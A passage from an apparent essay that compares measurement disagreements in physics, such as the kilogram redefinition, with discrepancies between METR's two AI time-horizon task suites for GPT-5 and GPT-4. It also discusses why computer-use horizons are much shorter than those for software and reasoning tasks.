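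So metrologists waited to adopt the new definition. In 2013 the committee responsible for mass standards set conditions for it. The committee wanted at least three independent results, from both methods, with small uncertainties and acceptable agreement. Laboratories improved or rebuilt their balances and made new silicon measurements. They also found that the reference weights BIPM used to calibrate other laboratories' weights had drifted by about 35 micrograms per kilogram. This error affected both methods, so laboratories using either one had to correct for it.

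By 2017 the four most precise measurements of the Planck constant were within about seven parts in 100 million of each other. They still varied more than their uncertainties predicted, so CODATA enlarged the uncertainties by a factor of 1.7. It then fixed the constant at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and the new definition of the kilogram took effect in May 2019. Laboratories still get slightly different kilograms from the two methods, so they use an agreed average while they work on the differences.

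Before they had the final results, the metrologists decided how much agreement they needed, based on what people use weights for. An AI company that plans to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain time horizon could likewise decide in advance how closely two separately timed suites must agree before it relies on either.

### Testing METR's two suites

The same test works on time horizons, but only after taking logarithms. METR's confidence intervals are lopsided, with much more room above the estimate than below, and they become roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of 138 minutes on the first suite, with a 95% interval of 68 to 281, and 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, with an interval of 117 to 480. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so

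$$u_1 = \frac{\ln(281/68)}{3.92} = 0.36, \qquad u_2 = \frac{\ln(480/117)}{3.92} = 0.36,$$

$$z = \frac{\ln(214/138)}{\sqrt{0.36^2+0.36^2}} \approx 0.9.$$

For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizons are 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) and 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5), and $z$ is about 1.6. Neither pair of horizons conflicts by the usual standard of $z = 2$. However, the intervals are so wide that GPT-5's two horizons would have to differ by a factor of about 2.7 to conflict.

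The test is also too lenient because the suites have 155 tasks in common. If those tasks happen to suit GPT-5, both horizons will be too long, and this error will not show up in the difference. When the errors correlate at $r$, the uncertainty of the difference is

$$\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2-2r\,u_1u_2}.$$

The earlier estimate of 0.79 for this correlation assumes that a horizon is a simple average over tasks. METR uses a more complicated calculation and revised some of the shared tasks, so the true correlation may be lower.

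| Correlation of errors | $z$ for GPT-5 | $z$ for GPT-4 (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.79 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

With the highest correlation, the GPT-4 results clearly conflict, with a $z$ of 3.5. The most extreme of the seven models that METR compared would reach that value by chance less than 1% of the time.

A constant error in the human times cannot explain the difference, because GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-5's rose. METR's explanation, that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, is plausible. METR could test it by calculating horizons separately for the tasks it kept, removed and added. If the explanation is right, neither horizon is wrong, but combining results from both suites in one trend could distort the estimated growth rate.

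### Why computer-use horizons are so short

Measurement error probably accounts for some of the 40- to 100-fold gap that METR found between time horizons for computer use and for software and reasoning. METR had to assume a slope for computer use, and it considers its OSWorld results very uncertain. But errors in human times seem unlikely to explain a factor of 40, because a task listed at two minutes would have to take people 80 minutes.

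Inaccurate mouse clicks better explain the gap on OSWorld, whose developers blamed them for 75% of the failures they examined. If better clicking turned three-quarters of a model's failures into successes, a model that succeeds on 20% of tasks would rise to 80%, and with a slope of 0.6 its horizon would be about 25 times as long. A model that started at 40% would rise to 85%, and its horizon would be about 12 times as long. Clicking could therefore explain a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it, because some tasks would fail for other reasons even with perfect clicks.

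Someone who wants to know if a model can plan a long task should treat bad clicking as a fault in the instrument, much like the residual air in NIST's vacuum chamber, but someone who wants the model to do office work through a screen should count it as a real weakness. Evaluators could separate planning from clicking by giving a model the same tasks through a screen and through text commands.

On present evidence, the models really are worse at computer use, so most of the gap is a difference between two quantities rather than a conflict between measurements of the same quantity, like the one over G.

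### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physicists can use theory to work out which results must agree. A proton should have the same radius whether a muon or an electron orbits it, so if the measured radii differ, either there is an error or the theory is wrong. No theory predicts how much a model's horizons should differ between two subjects, so a disagreement between AI tests can be hard to interpret even when both tests are accurate.

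The AI system being evaluated can also change or become unavailable. NIST could use BIPM's apparatus to measure the same constant more than a decade later, but METR could not retest some older models on its new suite because their developers had withdrawn them. Two teams that use different scaffolds may also be testing different systems under the same name.

Stated uncertainties also cover different things in physics and in METR's work. Physicists try to include every source of error they know of, although the history of G shows that they still miss some. METR's intervals cover the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but not the possibility that all its human times are too long. Two horizons can therefore differ by several times their combined uncertainty, as METR calculates it, because of a source of error that neither interval was meant to include.
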